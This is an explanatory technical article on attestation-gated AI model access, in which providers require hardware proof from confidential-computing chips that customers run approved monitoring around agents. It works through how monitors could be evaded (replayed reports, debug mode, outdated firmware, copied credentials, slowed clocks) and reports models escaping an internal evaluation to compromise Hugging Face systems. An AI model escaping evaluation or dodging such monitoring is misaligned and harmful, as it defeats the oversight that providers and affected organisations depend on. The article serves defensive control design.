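# Attestation-gated model access: requiring customers to prove that they run approved safety monitoring

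## What attestation-gated access is

Attestation-gated model access is a proposed way for an AI company to supervise what its business customers do with its most capable models. The company serves a customer only while the customer's computers keep supplying signed evidence that they run monitoring software the company has approved. Without that evidence, the company refuses requests or, if the customer hosts an encrypted copy of the model, withholds the decryption key. The evidence comes from security features that chip makers build into server processors. Most of the technique comes from confidential computing, a branch of computer security originally developed to run sensitive work on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner see it.

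### What a provider sees

A business customer normally uses a model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text to the provider's servers, which send text back. The provider therefore sees the prompts, the outputs and the account behind them, which for a chatbot is nearly everything of interest.

An agent is harder for the provider to monitor. It is a program that lets a model choose actions and then carries them out with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the rest of the agent runs on the customer's. The provider sees the model's request to run a command and whatever result the customer's software reports, but it does not see the command run. It also cannot see the machine's files, its outgoing network traffic, the passwords the agent holds, or any other models the customer uses, perhaps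 for steps that this provider would have refused.

OpenAI has acknowledged part of this gap. In April 2026 it began offering vetted security firms GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a variant of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that limits might apply, particularly to customers using third-party platforms, where it may find it harder to tell who is using the model, in what environment and for what purpose.

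The provider may not keep even the visible part for long. OpenAI offers eligible business customers zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately, but some serious risks show only across several. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one such case, documented by Anthropic. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

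Both companies have responded by scanning conversations that the customer stores. OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026, and Anthropic opened a public beta of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November. These systems let the provider monitor a longer stretch of the conversation, but they still work from prompts and responses, so they cover an agent's actions on the customer's machine only as far as the conversation reflects them.

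### A security firm as an example

Clients pay a hypothetical security firm to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The firm wants a model with fewer cyber restrictions, because ordinary models may refuse to write a working exploit. It plans to run its agent in a confidential virtual machine rented from a cloud company. The prompts for an authorised test and a criminal attack can look nearly identical to the model provider. The difference is which systems the agent connects to and whether their owners agreed.

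OpenAI already gates access for firms of this kind through Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite. Approved businesses can use the suite's most permissive tier, Daybreak Red, but they need separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised security model. OpenAI verifies the firm's security setup, checks that requests come from network addresses on an agreed list, and expects projects under zero data retention to use Private Safety Processing. It does not list hardware attestation as a condition, and the address check does not show what software sent a request.

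If the provider wanted more than this, it might ask the firm to run a program that records every action the agent takes and blocks connections to systems the client has not authorised. The firm could agree and then leave the program switched off, and the provider would have only the firm's word that it was running. Attestation is meant to give the provider evidence that the program is running, in a form the firm cannot fabricate.

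### The parties and the terms

The model provider controls the model and decides who may use it. The customer, here the security firm, wants to use the model and runs its own software around it. The host, here the cloud company, operates the physical machine, but a customer with its own servers can be its own host.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE usually encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the virtual machines' memory. With a confidential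 virtual machine, the hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only ciphertext, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Intel and AMD both make server processors with this feature. Earlier TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built programs, so they would have been poorly suited to running an agent with its tools and a monitor, which together are a large amount of ordinary software.

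A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. If anyone alters the software, the fingerprint changes. An attestation report contains the measurement and is signed with a key that the hardware protects. In remote attestation, a distant party obtains and checks this report. The party or service that checks the report, called the verifier, compares the measurement with its reference values, which are the measurements expected of approved software.

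All this depends on the trusted computing base: the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the evidence to be reliable. In the firm's case, it includes the processor and its firmware, the chip maker's system for certifying keys, and the operating system and monitor inside the virtual machine. It is designed to exclude the cloud company's hypervisor. A fault anywhere in the base can give the provider a misleading report that passes every check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the same tools to scoring grant proposals, therefore treats a valid report as evidence whose strength depends on the TEE, how current the list of approved software is, and how much one trusts the chip maker.

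In the access scheme, the monitor is the approved software in the customer's environment that inspects, records or blocks what the model or agent does. The gate is the rule for granting or refusing access based on the verifier's result, and the service that applies that rule.

### The scheme in five steps

With the security firm as the customer, the scheme runs as follows.

1. The provider publishes the approved software, a machine image with the monitor in it, together with the reference values for that image.
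2. The firm launches the image in a confidential virtual machine at its cloud company, and the processor measures the image as it loads.
3. The virtual machine obtains an attestation report from the processor and sends it to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks that a genuine processor signed the report, that the report is recent, and that the measurement matches a reference value.
5. The gate grants access for a limited period. Access lapses at the end of it unless the firm has sent fresh evidence.

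Permissions expire because a report describes a machine at one moment, and the verifier's knowledge keeps changing. Researchers may find a vulnerability in the processor's firmware a week after the firm's machine passed. Gloria Z argues that once a patch exists, machines on the old version should immediately count as insecure. If permissions are short-lived, the provider can remove the old version from its approved list and wait for existing permissions to expire.

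### Gated service and gated weights

Two arrangements fit this outline, and they differ in where the model runs.

In a gated service, the model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer attests to the environment where its agent runs. The security firm's case is an example. Enforcement is fairly simple because every request passes through the provider's machines, and the provider can stop answering.

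With gated weights, the provider ships the model itself. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, travel in encrypted form to hardware outside the provider's control. A key-release service hands over the decryption key only after a successful attestation. The security firm might want this if a client did not allow its data to leave the building. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published designs for this arrangement. Its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains the commercial motive, which is that most of the data businesses want to use lies outside the public cloud, and owners of proprietary models will not send their models there if the machine's administrator can copy the weights.

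NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party may do. The model provider defines the approved workload and the conditions for releasing the key. The operator of the machines can switch them off but never gets readable weights. The enterprise that owns the data decides what goes into the model and which logs to keep. This design guards against theft but does not require the customer to run a safety monitor. The model provider could add one, since NVIDIA lets it choose the contents of the machine image. But a monitor that reported to the provider would conflict with the design, which does not give the provider access to the enterprise's operational logs.

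Access is also harder to end. Once the provider releases the key, the decrypted weights sit in protected memory on someone else's machine, and the provider cannot cut the customer off by refusing further requests. The approved software has to stop by itself when its permission expires, so the provider depends on the attested code for enforcement as well as monitoring.

### The direction of the proof

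Companies usually use confidential computing to let users verify the service they are using. Gloria Z describes private AI products from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller firm Tinfoil in which the user's software checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel to it. The companies are trying to show that they cannot read what users type. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI is testing a similar system, private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing.

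Most research on attested safety measures has gone in that direction. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety benchmarks inside TEEs so that users could verify that the model answering them had passed an audit. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 proposal, would place the provider's monitoring in an attested TEE under a plan that both sides sign, so that the monitored party could check that nobody had secretly widened the monitoring.

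The closest working example of the customer's side of the gate is a prototype by Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It addresses the risk that an agent developer advertises a guardrail, meaning a filter on what the agent does and says, but doesn't run it. The prototype runs an open-source guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, inside a wrapper program that handles everything passing in and out of the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper and the guardrail. The developer's own agent loads afterwards and stays private. Each response can then come with a report that ties it to the measured guardrail.

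Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. These are easy attacks, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but is little evidence that it would withstand a determined opponent. The protection slowed the guardrail and the agent by 25 to 38 per cent, and producing a report took about a tenth of a second. The machine cost only about 19 cents an hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the enclave had to hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory.

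Jin and colleagues' agent used OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 through an API, and they sent the proof that its guardrail had run to the agent's users. The prototype would have been a small gated service if the proof had gone to OpenAI instead and OpenAI had answered the agent's requests only when the proof checked out. Jin and colleagues warn that the proof shows only that the guardrail ran, not that the agent is safe.

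Sending the proof from customer to provider also changes who has a reason to cheat. In ordinary confidential computing the customer distrusts the host, but in attestation-gated access the provider distrusts the customer, who chooses the machine, pays for it and decides what else to run beside it. The risk is smaller in the example because the firm rents hardware in a cloud company's building, where the firm's staff cannot reach it.

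### Present status

Interest in controls over agents grew in 2026 after models escaped during AI laboratories' own tests, not while customers were using them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reported that two unreleased OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model the company places at its Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

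Most of the parts needed for attestation-gated access already exist. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out confidential virtual machines, and NVIDIA's H100 processor can attest its own state alongside them. NVIDIA's designs also cover the release of model keys. Jin and colleagues have published the code for their attested guardrail. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes a platform NVIDIA now offers that confines agents and can watch them from separate hardware. Daybreak gates access, but without attestation.

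Nobody appears to run a complete system of attestation-gated access. By the end of November 2026, no frontier developer had announced that it requires attested monitoring in the customer's environment as a condition of access to a model. Among deployed products, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards come closest. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* quotes a member of Anthropic's staff who described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". Attestation-gated access also requires provider-supplied software working on the customer's side. But according to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's scanning software, in occasional 15-minute passes over the stored conversations. Anthropic can be confident that the scans take place because a cloud company carries them out, and neither Metz nor Help Net Security mentions any attestation of the customer's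 own machines.

OpenAI is at least studying the technologies behind attestation-gated access. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads the company's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes building safety guardrails on confidential computing and remote attestation. Tetali calls the subject "an open area of exploration" and lists software updates, incidents and customers' appeals among the problems still to work out.

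## How hardware proves what software is running

The cloud company's hypervisor loads the security firm's virtual machine, but the design gives nobody a reason to trust the hypervisor. The firm could also ask it to load a different image from the approved one. The measurement and the signature must therefore resist tampering by both companies.

### From power-on to the monitor

Suppose the cloud company uses Intel processors with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Inside each virtual machine, the firmware sets up the virtual hardware and starts the boot loader, which starts the operating system's kernel. The kernel then starts the applications, here the monitor and the agent.

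The TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a protected mode of the processor, does the measuring because the hypervisor could record false measurements. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, a special loader helps verify the module's digital signature and records its measurement and security version. As the hypervisor builds the new machine, the module measures the firmware and keeps the result in a register, a small store that holds one hash.

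Four more registers cover what happens after launch. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* describes how Google uses them. The first records the firmware's configuration, the second the boot loader, and the third the kernel and the command line that sets its options. The fourth is for the user, and the module does not fill it automatically, so the provider's image would need code that adds a hash of the monitor to it. Otherwise the evidence might identify the kernel but not the monitor.

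In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one and records the hash before starting it. Suppose the firm substitutes a kernel that records the approved monitor's hash but never runs the monitor. The boot loader records the altered kernel's hash before starting it, and the kernel cannot remove that entry.

Systems differ in which register they use for each component. enclaive's *Attestation Report*, documentation from a vendor of confidential-computing software, describes firmware that records the kernel in the register that Google uses for the boot loader. A provider that approves one image for two cloud companies may therefore need two sets of reference values.

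### The register rule

A runtime register starts at zero and changes only by this rule:

R_new = H(R_old || H(component))

H is a hash function, in TDX the standard function SHA-384, which produces 384 bits. The sign || joins two values end to end. Software in the virtual machine passes the component's hash to the TDX module, which joins it to the register's present contents, hashes the whole and stores the result. If the boot loader, kernel and monitor all went into one register, it would pass through three values:

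R1 = H(0 || H(boot loader))

R2 = H(R1 || H(kernel))

R3 = H(R2 || H(monitor))

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, but a toy version shows the effect. In this version, the boot loader has the fingerprint 12, the kernel 45 and the monitor 80. Each update multiplies the register by 7, adds the new fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

| What the machine loads | After the first | After the second | After the third |
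|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader (12), kernel (45), monitor (80) | 12 | 28 | 74 |
| Boot loader (12), altered kernel (46), monitor (80) | 12 | 29 | 81 |
| Boot loader (12), monitor (80), kernel (45) | 12 | 63 | 82 |

The provider expects 74. A small change to the kernel gives 81 even though the monitor is genuine, because the third value depends on the second. Loading the same components in a different order gives 82. If the firm leaves out the monitor, the register stays at 28.

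Under the toy rule, a firm that ended on 81 could bring the register back to 74 by loading a fourth component with the fingerprint 12. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a component that would bring the register to a chosen value, so the firm cannot hide earlier entries by adding new ones.

Anyone who has the components can calculate the expected value in advance, which is how the provider would obtain its reference values. *Cryptographic attestation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, works through one such calculation with real data. The calculation hashes 48 zero bytes, the register's starting value, followed by the unhashed identifier of an access role. For software, AWS's build tool prints the expected measurements when it creates the image.

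### Machines without runtime registers

AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP, short for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging. A security processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine's initial memory. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), for each four-kilobyte page that the hypervisor inserts, the firmware hashes together the measurement so far, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's type, address and access permissions. Loading the same code at a different address therefore changes the measurement.

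Some pages have unpredictable contents, such as the page of secret keys that the firmware creates for each machine. When the firmware measures these pages, it substitutes zeros for the contents but still includes each page's type and address. The hypervisor may also insert ordinary pages without having their contents measured, but this is detectable because their type and address change the measurement.

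The measurement becomes final just before the virtual machine first runs. If the machine later reads its kernel or monitor from a disk, the hardware does not add that software to the measurement. AMD's report also has no runtime registers, which Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX* calls possibly the most notable difference between AMD's technology and Intel's.

Whoever builds the image can make the launch measurement cover later components indirectly by putting their expected hashes in the initial memory, along with code that blocks any component that does not match. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes a product whose launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the main file system and the application's configuration file.

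Another option is a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of a security chip with registers of this kind. Google Cloud provides one on its AMD machines but warns that software, rather than the AMD hardware, attests the module's measurements. If the monitor were recorded only there, the model provider would have to trust Google's software as well as AMD's chip.

### What a report contains

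The virtual machine can ask for a report at any time. On AMD's hardware, the virtual machine encrypts the request with a key from its secrets page. The hypervisor passes the message to the security processor but cannot read it, and because the messages are numbered, it cannot replay an old one. The hypervisor can still withhold messages or set the firmware to put zeros in place of the signature. A hostile cloud company could therefore stop the firm from proving anything, but it could not forge a proof this way.

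The report contains the launch measurement and, on Intel's hardware, the runtime registers. The launch measurement shows whether the machine started from different firmware or a different initial image. The runtime registers show whether approved firmware then loaded an altered kernel or never loaded the monitor.

Another field gives the security version of the processor's firmware. Without it, a host could run the approved image on old firmware with a known flaw and use the flaw to read or alter the machine's memory, and the software measurement would still be correct. AMD's version field covers the processor's microcode and several layers of software on the security processor.

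AMD lets a host install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if something goes wrong. During that period, the firmware signs reports with a key for the older version, so the host cannot use them to prove that it has a security patch while it can still remove that patch.

The report also has a field, 512 bits long on AMD's hardware, that the virtual machine can fill with any data. One of its two uses in the access scheme is to show that the report is new. The verifier sends a long random number, called the challenge, and the virtual machine puts it in the field. The firm then cannot save a report from Monday, when the monitor was running, and send it again on Friday with the monitor off, because Friday's challenge is different.

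The virtual machine also creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and puts the public key in the same field. The verifier can then require whoever uses the connection to prove they hold the private key. Without this step, the firm could obtain a report from an approved machine and redirect the connection to another one. If the public key and the challenge do not both fit in the field, the virtual machine can put a hash of the two there and send the originals alongside the report. The verifier then hashes the originals and checks that the result matches the hash in the report.

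AMD's firmware does not interpret the free field, so the guarantee depends on who can write to it. The host can request a report on the firm's virtual machine without the machine's involvement, but the firmware then fills the free field with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host. AMD states that when the virtual machine requests the report, a valid signature proves that the data in the field came from the machine the report describes.

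The verifier must also check the virtual machine's policy, a set of permissions fixed at launch. One permission allows debugging, which lets the host use the firmware to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. AMD's launch measurement does not include the policy, so a copy of the approved image with debugging on still has the expected measurement. An Amazon enclave in debug mode instead produces a document whose measurements are all zeros.

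AMD's policy can also permit a migration agent, a second virtual machine that can move the first to other hardware. AMD counts the agent as part of the trusted computing base, and advises anyone who checks the first machine's report to check the agent's report as well.

### From the chip's secret to the manufacturer's certificate

The approved measurement is not secret, so anyone could put it in a fake report. Only the signature distinguishes a real report from a fake. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel et al., 2022) traces AMD's signature to a secret that the manufacturer fuses into the chip.

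The chip signs with an attestation key that it derives from chip-specific secrets and the firmware's security version. It can derive keys for its current version and older ones, but not for newer ones. A host with outdated firmware therefore cannot obtain a signature for the patched version.

AMD issues a signed certificate stating that the public key matching the attestation key belongs to genuine AMD hardware at a particular firmware version. The verifier starts from AMD's root certificate, which it has obtained independently, and follows the signatures to the attestation key's certificate. It then uses the public key in that certificate to check the report.

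The untrusted host can deliver the certificates, because a false one would fail the check against AMD's root. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, a virtual machine can request its report and receive certificate data from the hypervisor with it.

AMD also offers cloud companies a different attestation key. AMD generates the key from a seed that it keeps for each participating company, and encrypts it so that only the intended chip can load it. A report signed with this key links the machine to a particular cloud company. This could help a model provider that wants to keep the hardware out of the customer's reach.

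Intel adds a step before the signature. The TDX module first produces a report with an authentication code that only software on the same processor can check. A small protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify through a chain of certificates ending at Intel. Ménétrey and colleagues describe this process for SGX, Intel's earlier technology, and TDX relies on SGX enclaves for the same purpose.

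### AMD, Intel and Amazon compared

AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX are processor features that several cloud companies rent out. Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon's own cloud, divides trust differently.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine | A smaller virtual machine, the enclave, split off from the customer's ordinary one |
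| Who stays outside | The host's hypervisor and administrators | The host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators | The customer's ordinary virtual machine and its administrators |
| What it measures | The initial memory, page by page | The firmware at launch, then later software in four registers | The enclave image, its kernel and its applications, with optional checks on the image's signer and the parent machine |
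| Whose signature counts | AMD's | Intel's | Amazon's |

AMD's processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory. They can also encrypt the contents of their registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor, a feature that AMD dates to 2017 in a white paper. AMD's SEV-SNP adds a table that prevents the hypervisor from assigning one page of memory to two virtual machines at once.

With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation and signs the evidence. Amazon is the host, the hypervisor's author and the certificate authority, so Amazon, or anyone who gained control of its signing system, could fake a report without needing a separate chip maker's signature. This is a serious weakness for a company that wants to hide data from its cloud host. It matters less to a model provider whose main worry is the customer, because the customer does not control Amazon's hypervisor. The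 provider still has to rely on Amazon, and a customer cannot use the service on another company's hardware.

A Nitro document has no equivalent of AMD's firmware version, so the verifier also relies on Amazon to keep the hypervisor patched. According to AWS, the document contains the measurements and a certificate that expires three hours after issue, and may also contain a public key, a challenge and other data. AWS tells the verifier to check the document by decoding it, following the certificates to Amazon's root, and confirming the signature.

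Amazon provides similar evidence for ordinary virtual machines, but this evidence doesn't cover the first stage of startup. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that two registers, which generally measure the initial boot code, always hold constant values on these machines, so they provide no evidence of which boot code ran. Amazon controls that code and keeps the values constant so that it can update the code without disrupting customers' checks.

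Amazon and AMD both let a verifier identify software by its signer as well as by its exact contents. One Nitro register holds a measurement of the certificate used to sign the enclave image. AMD's processors accept a signed block containing the expected launch measurement, stop the launch if the actual measurement differs, and include a hash of the signer's public key in the attestation report. If the provider signed each release of its monitoring image, it could accept them all under one rule. But old releases with known faults would also pass unless the provider checked a version number too. Exact measurements avoid that problem but require a new reference value for every release.

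### Evidence from the GPU

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. The CPU's attestation report measures neither. This gap matters most when the provider ships encrypted weights to the customer's hardware, because the weights end up in the GPU's memory. It also matters if the monitor is a model that needs a GPU.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs with confidential computing can produce a separate report. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with the device's own key. The key's certificate chain ends at NVIDIA, so a verifier that accepts both reports relies on two manufacturers and has to handle two formats. Prem's *Attestation* explains that the company, which sells access to AI models, checks both kinds of report. Prem has published separate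 code libraries for NVIDIA's, AMD's and Intel's reports.

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report do not show that the two chips work together, because the firm could send reports from different machines. Secret Network links the reports by putting two values in the CPU report's free field: the fingerprint of the virtual machine's connection certificate, followed by the random number from the GPU's report. The verifier checks that both reports contain the same random number.

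The matching number alone does not link the GPU to the virtual machine, because someone could pass the number to a GPU in another building and bring back a valid answer. The link also depends on the software inside the virtual machine, which has to send the number to the GPU it will use, check the reply, set up an encrypted connection to that device, and withhold the model until these steps succeed. The CPU's report lets the verifier confirm that the virtual machine loaded software that does this.

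If the certificate fingerprint and the GPU's random number are each 256 bits long, they fill AMD's free field and leave no room for the verifier's challenge. To save space, the challenge could also serve as the GPU's random number. Alternatively, the virtual machine could hash the challenge, its public key and the GPU's whole report together and put the result in the field.

### What a valid report allows the provider to conclude

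The verifier in the security firm's case has to check the firmware version, the debugging policy and the public key, as well as the signature, the measurement and the challenge. For a machine on AMD hardware, the reasoning is as follows.

1. The signature matches a key that AMD certified. If nobody has extracted or leaked that key, genuine AMD hardware signed the report.
2. The key belongs to a particular firmware version, and a chip cannot derive keys for versions newer than its own. The chip therefore had at least that version when it signed.
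3. Firmware of that version measures software correctly, assuming that it has no undiscovered flaw. The measurement equals the provider's reference value, so the virtual machine started from the approved image. The policy shows that debugging is off.
4. The free field contains the verifier's challenge, which nobody could have predicted. The machine therefore requested the report after the verifier sent the challenge.
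5. The same field contains a public key. If the approved software keeps the private key to itself, whoever proves possession of that key is communicating from this virtual machine.

The provider can conclude that the virtual machine that answered this challenge and holds this key loaded the approved image on genuine hardware with at least the stated firmware version. The challenge establishes when the report was made, but not when the virtual machine launched. The launch may have been three weeks earlier, and AMD's measurement does not cover later changes to the software.

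## How the provider checks the evidence and grants access

The verifier can use a valid report to work out which software the security firm's virtual machine loaded. The model provider still needs a rule for granting access based on that software, and a way to end the access later.

### The access rule

The gate grants access only if six conditions hold together:

access = valid signature chain AND fresh challenge AND approved measurement AND acceptable firmware AND debugging off AND credential bound to the machine's key

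Each condition blocks a different way of using the model without the monitor, so the provider should refuse access to a machine that fails even one of them.

| Condition | What the firm could do without it |
|---|---|
| The signatures lead to the chip maker's root certificate | Write its own report and copy in the approved measurement, which is public |
| The report contains the verifier's latest challenge | Send a report it saved while the monitor was running |
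| The measurement is on the approved list | Run an image with no monitor and submit a truthful report of it |
| The firmware version is acceptable | With the host's help, run the approved image on firmware with a known flaw and alter its memory |
| Debugging is off | With the host's help, read the machine's memory and take its keys |
| The credential works only with a key held inside the virtual machine | Copy the credential to another machine and use the model there |

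Developers sometimes leave a condition out by mistake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists two advisories from August 2026 about such omissions. Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, could accept an AMD report whose free field was empty or missing. Without data in that field, the challenge and the machine's key provide no protection. Edgeless Systems' Contrast generated policies that failed to detect some substituted images, which undermines the measurement check. The advisories give severity scores of 9.1 out of 10 for Cocos AI and at least 9 for Contrast.

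The verifier also has to compare the software's measurements rather than its name, because a modified program can keep its old name but cannot reproduce the old measurements. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design in which the name selects the policy and the policy then requires particular measurements.

All six conditions concern the machine, not who is using it. Because the provider publishes the image, a criminal group could rent a confidential virtual machine, launch the image and meet all six. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) recommends that attestation complement ordinary authentication rather than replace it. The gate would therefore also check the firm's account, much as OpenAI vets businesses for Daybreak. It would then issue a credential that names both the account and the machine's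 key.

### Who examines the evidence

The standard terms for these exchanges come from RFC 9334, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the firm's virtual machine. The verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party, here the gate, acts on the result. The provider can run the verifier itself or have someone else run it.

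RFC 9334 describes two ways for the evidence to reach the verifier. In the background-check model, the firm's machine sends the evidence to the gate, which has the verifier examine it. In the passport model, the machine sends the evidence directly to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and sends that result to the gate.

The AI company Cohere uses both flows in an encrypted deployment of its models. Here the customer checks the machines that run the model, which is the reverse of gated access. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, on AMD hardware a proxy program on the customer's side sends a new challenge, receives the raw evidence, and checks it against AMD's certificates and an approved policy. For the GPU, the proxy asks an NVIDIA service to compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, checks NVIDIA's signature on the verdict, and then applies the policy.

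On Intel hardware, the deployment sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. If the evidence matches the policy, Intel issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. If the evidence does not match, Intel issues no token and the proxy refuses the connection.

In an access gate, the provider would run the proxy's checks and the firm's machine would supply the evidence. Mihalcea considers the background-check model essential where freshness matters most. The passport model scales better and works when the relying party cannot reach the verifier. A provider with many customers might also prefer the passport model because the chip maker's service would handle the different evidence formats.

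The passport model also makes the provider depend on the outside verifier. Intel partly addresses this by letting a customer submit a token and receive proof that the services that issued it ran unmodified code inside Intel's own SGX enclaves. The gate must also check which policy the verifier applied. Intel's token includes the policy's name and hash. A gate that checked only Intel's signature might accept a genuine token issued under a lax policy that the firm had written itself.

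### Access to a hosted model

An ordinary API key is a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. If the provider sent the firm one after a successful check, an employee could copy it from the approved machine to a laptop with no monitor, and the provider would not be able to tell.

To prevent this, the gate issues a bound credential after the six checks. It is signed and contains the public key from the report's free field, the firm's account and an expiry time, say ten minutes later. With each request, the virtual machine sends the credential and proves that it holds the matching private key, for example by signing part of the request. The credential copied to the laptop fails because the private key is still in the virtual machine's protected memory.

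Before the ten minutes are up, the machine answers a new challenge and receives a new credential, which makes at least 144 renewals a day. If each report took a tenth of a second, as in Jin and colleagues' prototype, producing them would occupy the machine for about 15 seconds a day, so computing time is no obstacle to short-lived credentials. The main drawback is that the firm needs a working verifier every ten minutes.

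The gate could also require new evidence before certain requests. Mihalcea's list of uses includes an AI agent that must present fresh evidence, over its existing connection, before a high-impact action such as a payment or a privileged command. The model provider could similarly require fresh evidence for requests for working exploits and accept the ten-minute credential for routine requests.

### How long a withdrawn version keeps access

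The provider withdraws version 4 of its image after learning that a fault in it lets an agent avoid the monitor. The verifier uses its own copy of the revocation list, which it downloads every hour.

Suppose the verifier downloads the list at 12:00 and the provider withdraws version 4 at 12:01. At 12:59 the firm's machine, still running version 4, can renew its credential because the verifier's copy of the list does not yet show the withdrawal. At 13:00 the verifier downloads the new list and stops approving version 4. The credential renewed at 12:59 works until 13:09, 68 minutes after the withdrawal.

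The longest possible delay is the refresh interval plus the credential's lifetime, here 60 + 10 = 70 minutes. If withdrawals come at random times and the firm renews only when a credential expires, the average delay is about 35 minutes.

Shortening the credential's lifetime to one minute would only reduce the maximum delay to 61 minutes. Keeping the ten-minute credential but refreshing the list every five minutes would reduce it to 15. To nearly eliminate the delay, a provider could have the gate check the current list at every request and refuse credentials for version 4 even if they hadn't expired.

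The passport model can add to the delay. If the outside verifier's token lasts five minutes and the gate does not check the list itself, the firm could obtain a token just before the refresh, present it almost five minutes later, and then use the resulting credential for another ten minutes, which raises the maximum delay to 75 minutes.

These figures assume that every download succeeds. If the verifier kept its old copy of the list after a failed download, version 4 could keep its access indefinitely. The provider can prevent that by setting a maximum age for the list. With a limit of three hours, the worst case would be 190 minutes.

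### Releasing the key to a model on outside hardware

The firm might run gated weights in a client's building, in which case the service that holds the decryption key controls access to them. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* lists the components such a system needs: a measured virtual-machine image, a CPU and GPU in confidential-computing mode, a verifier, a key-management service, and logging.

When the firm launches the image, the key service sends a challenge, and the machine returns fresh evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the image, the launch configuration and the firmware. The service releases the key only if all of this evidence matches its policy. NVIDIA requires the system to "fail closed", or refuse if the evidence, the reference values, the policy or the supporting certificates do not match.

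The key must not pass through storage that the host can read or through the ordinary tools for managing virtual machines. The service can meet this requirement by encrypting the key so that only the private key inside the attested machine can decrypt it. The weights stay encrypted outside that machine.

NVIDIA also requires a record of each attestation and key release, but the record must not contain prompts, responses, weights, keys or customer data. The provider could learn from it when a machine received the key, but not what the model did afterwards.

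In NVIDIA's design, a key-release authority controls the reference values and the release policy. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. Such an administrator could approve a false measurement and let an image with no monitor obtain the key.

After the provider releases the key, the approved software has to end access by itself. It could ask for renewal every ten minutes and erase the key and the decrypted weights if the provider refuses, but this requires a reliable clock. A host that could slow the virtual machine's clock could stretch ten minutes into hours.

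An early demonstration did not rely on a clock because it required permission before every use. *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the prototype, which the security company Mithril Security built with the institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. A "custodian" owned the model, and a "borrower" ran it inside an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's own hardware. The enclave started without the model and sent its attestation to the custodian's server, which checked the evidence and then sent the model over an encrypted connection.

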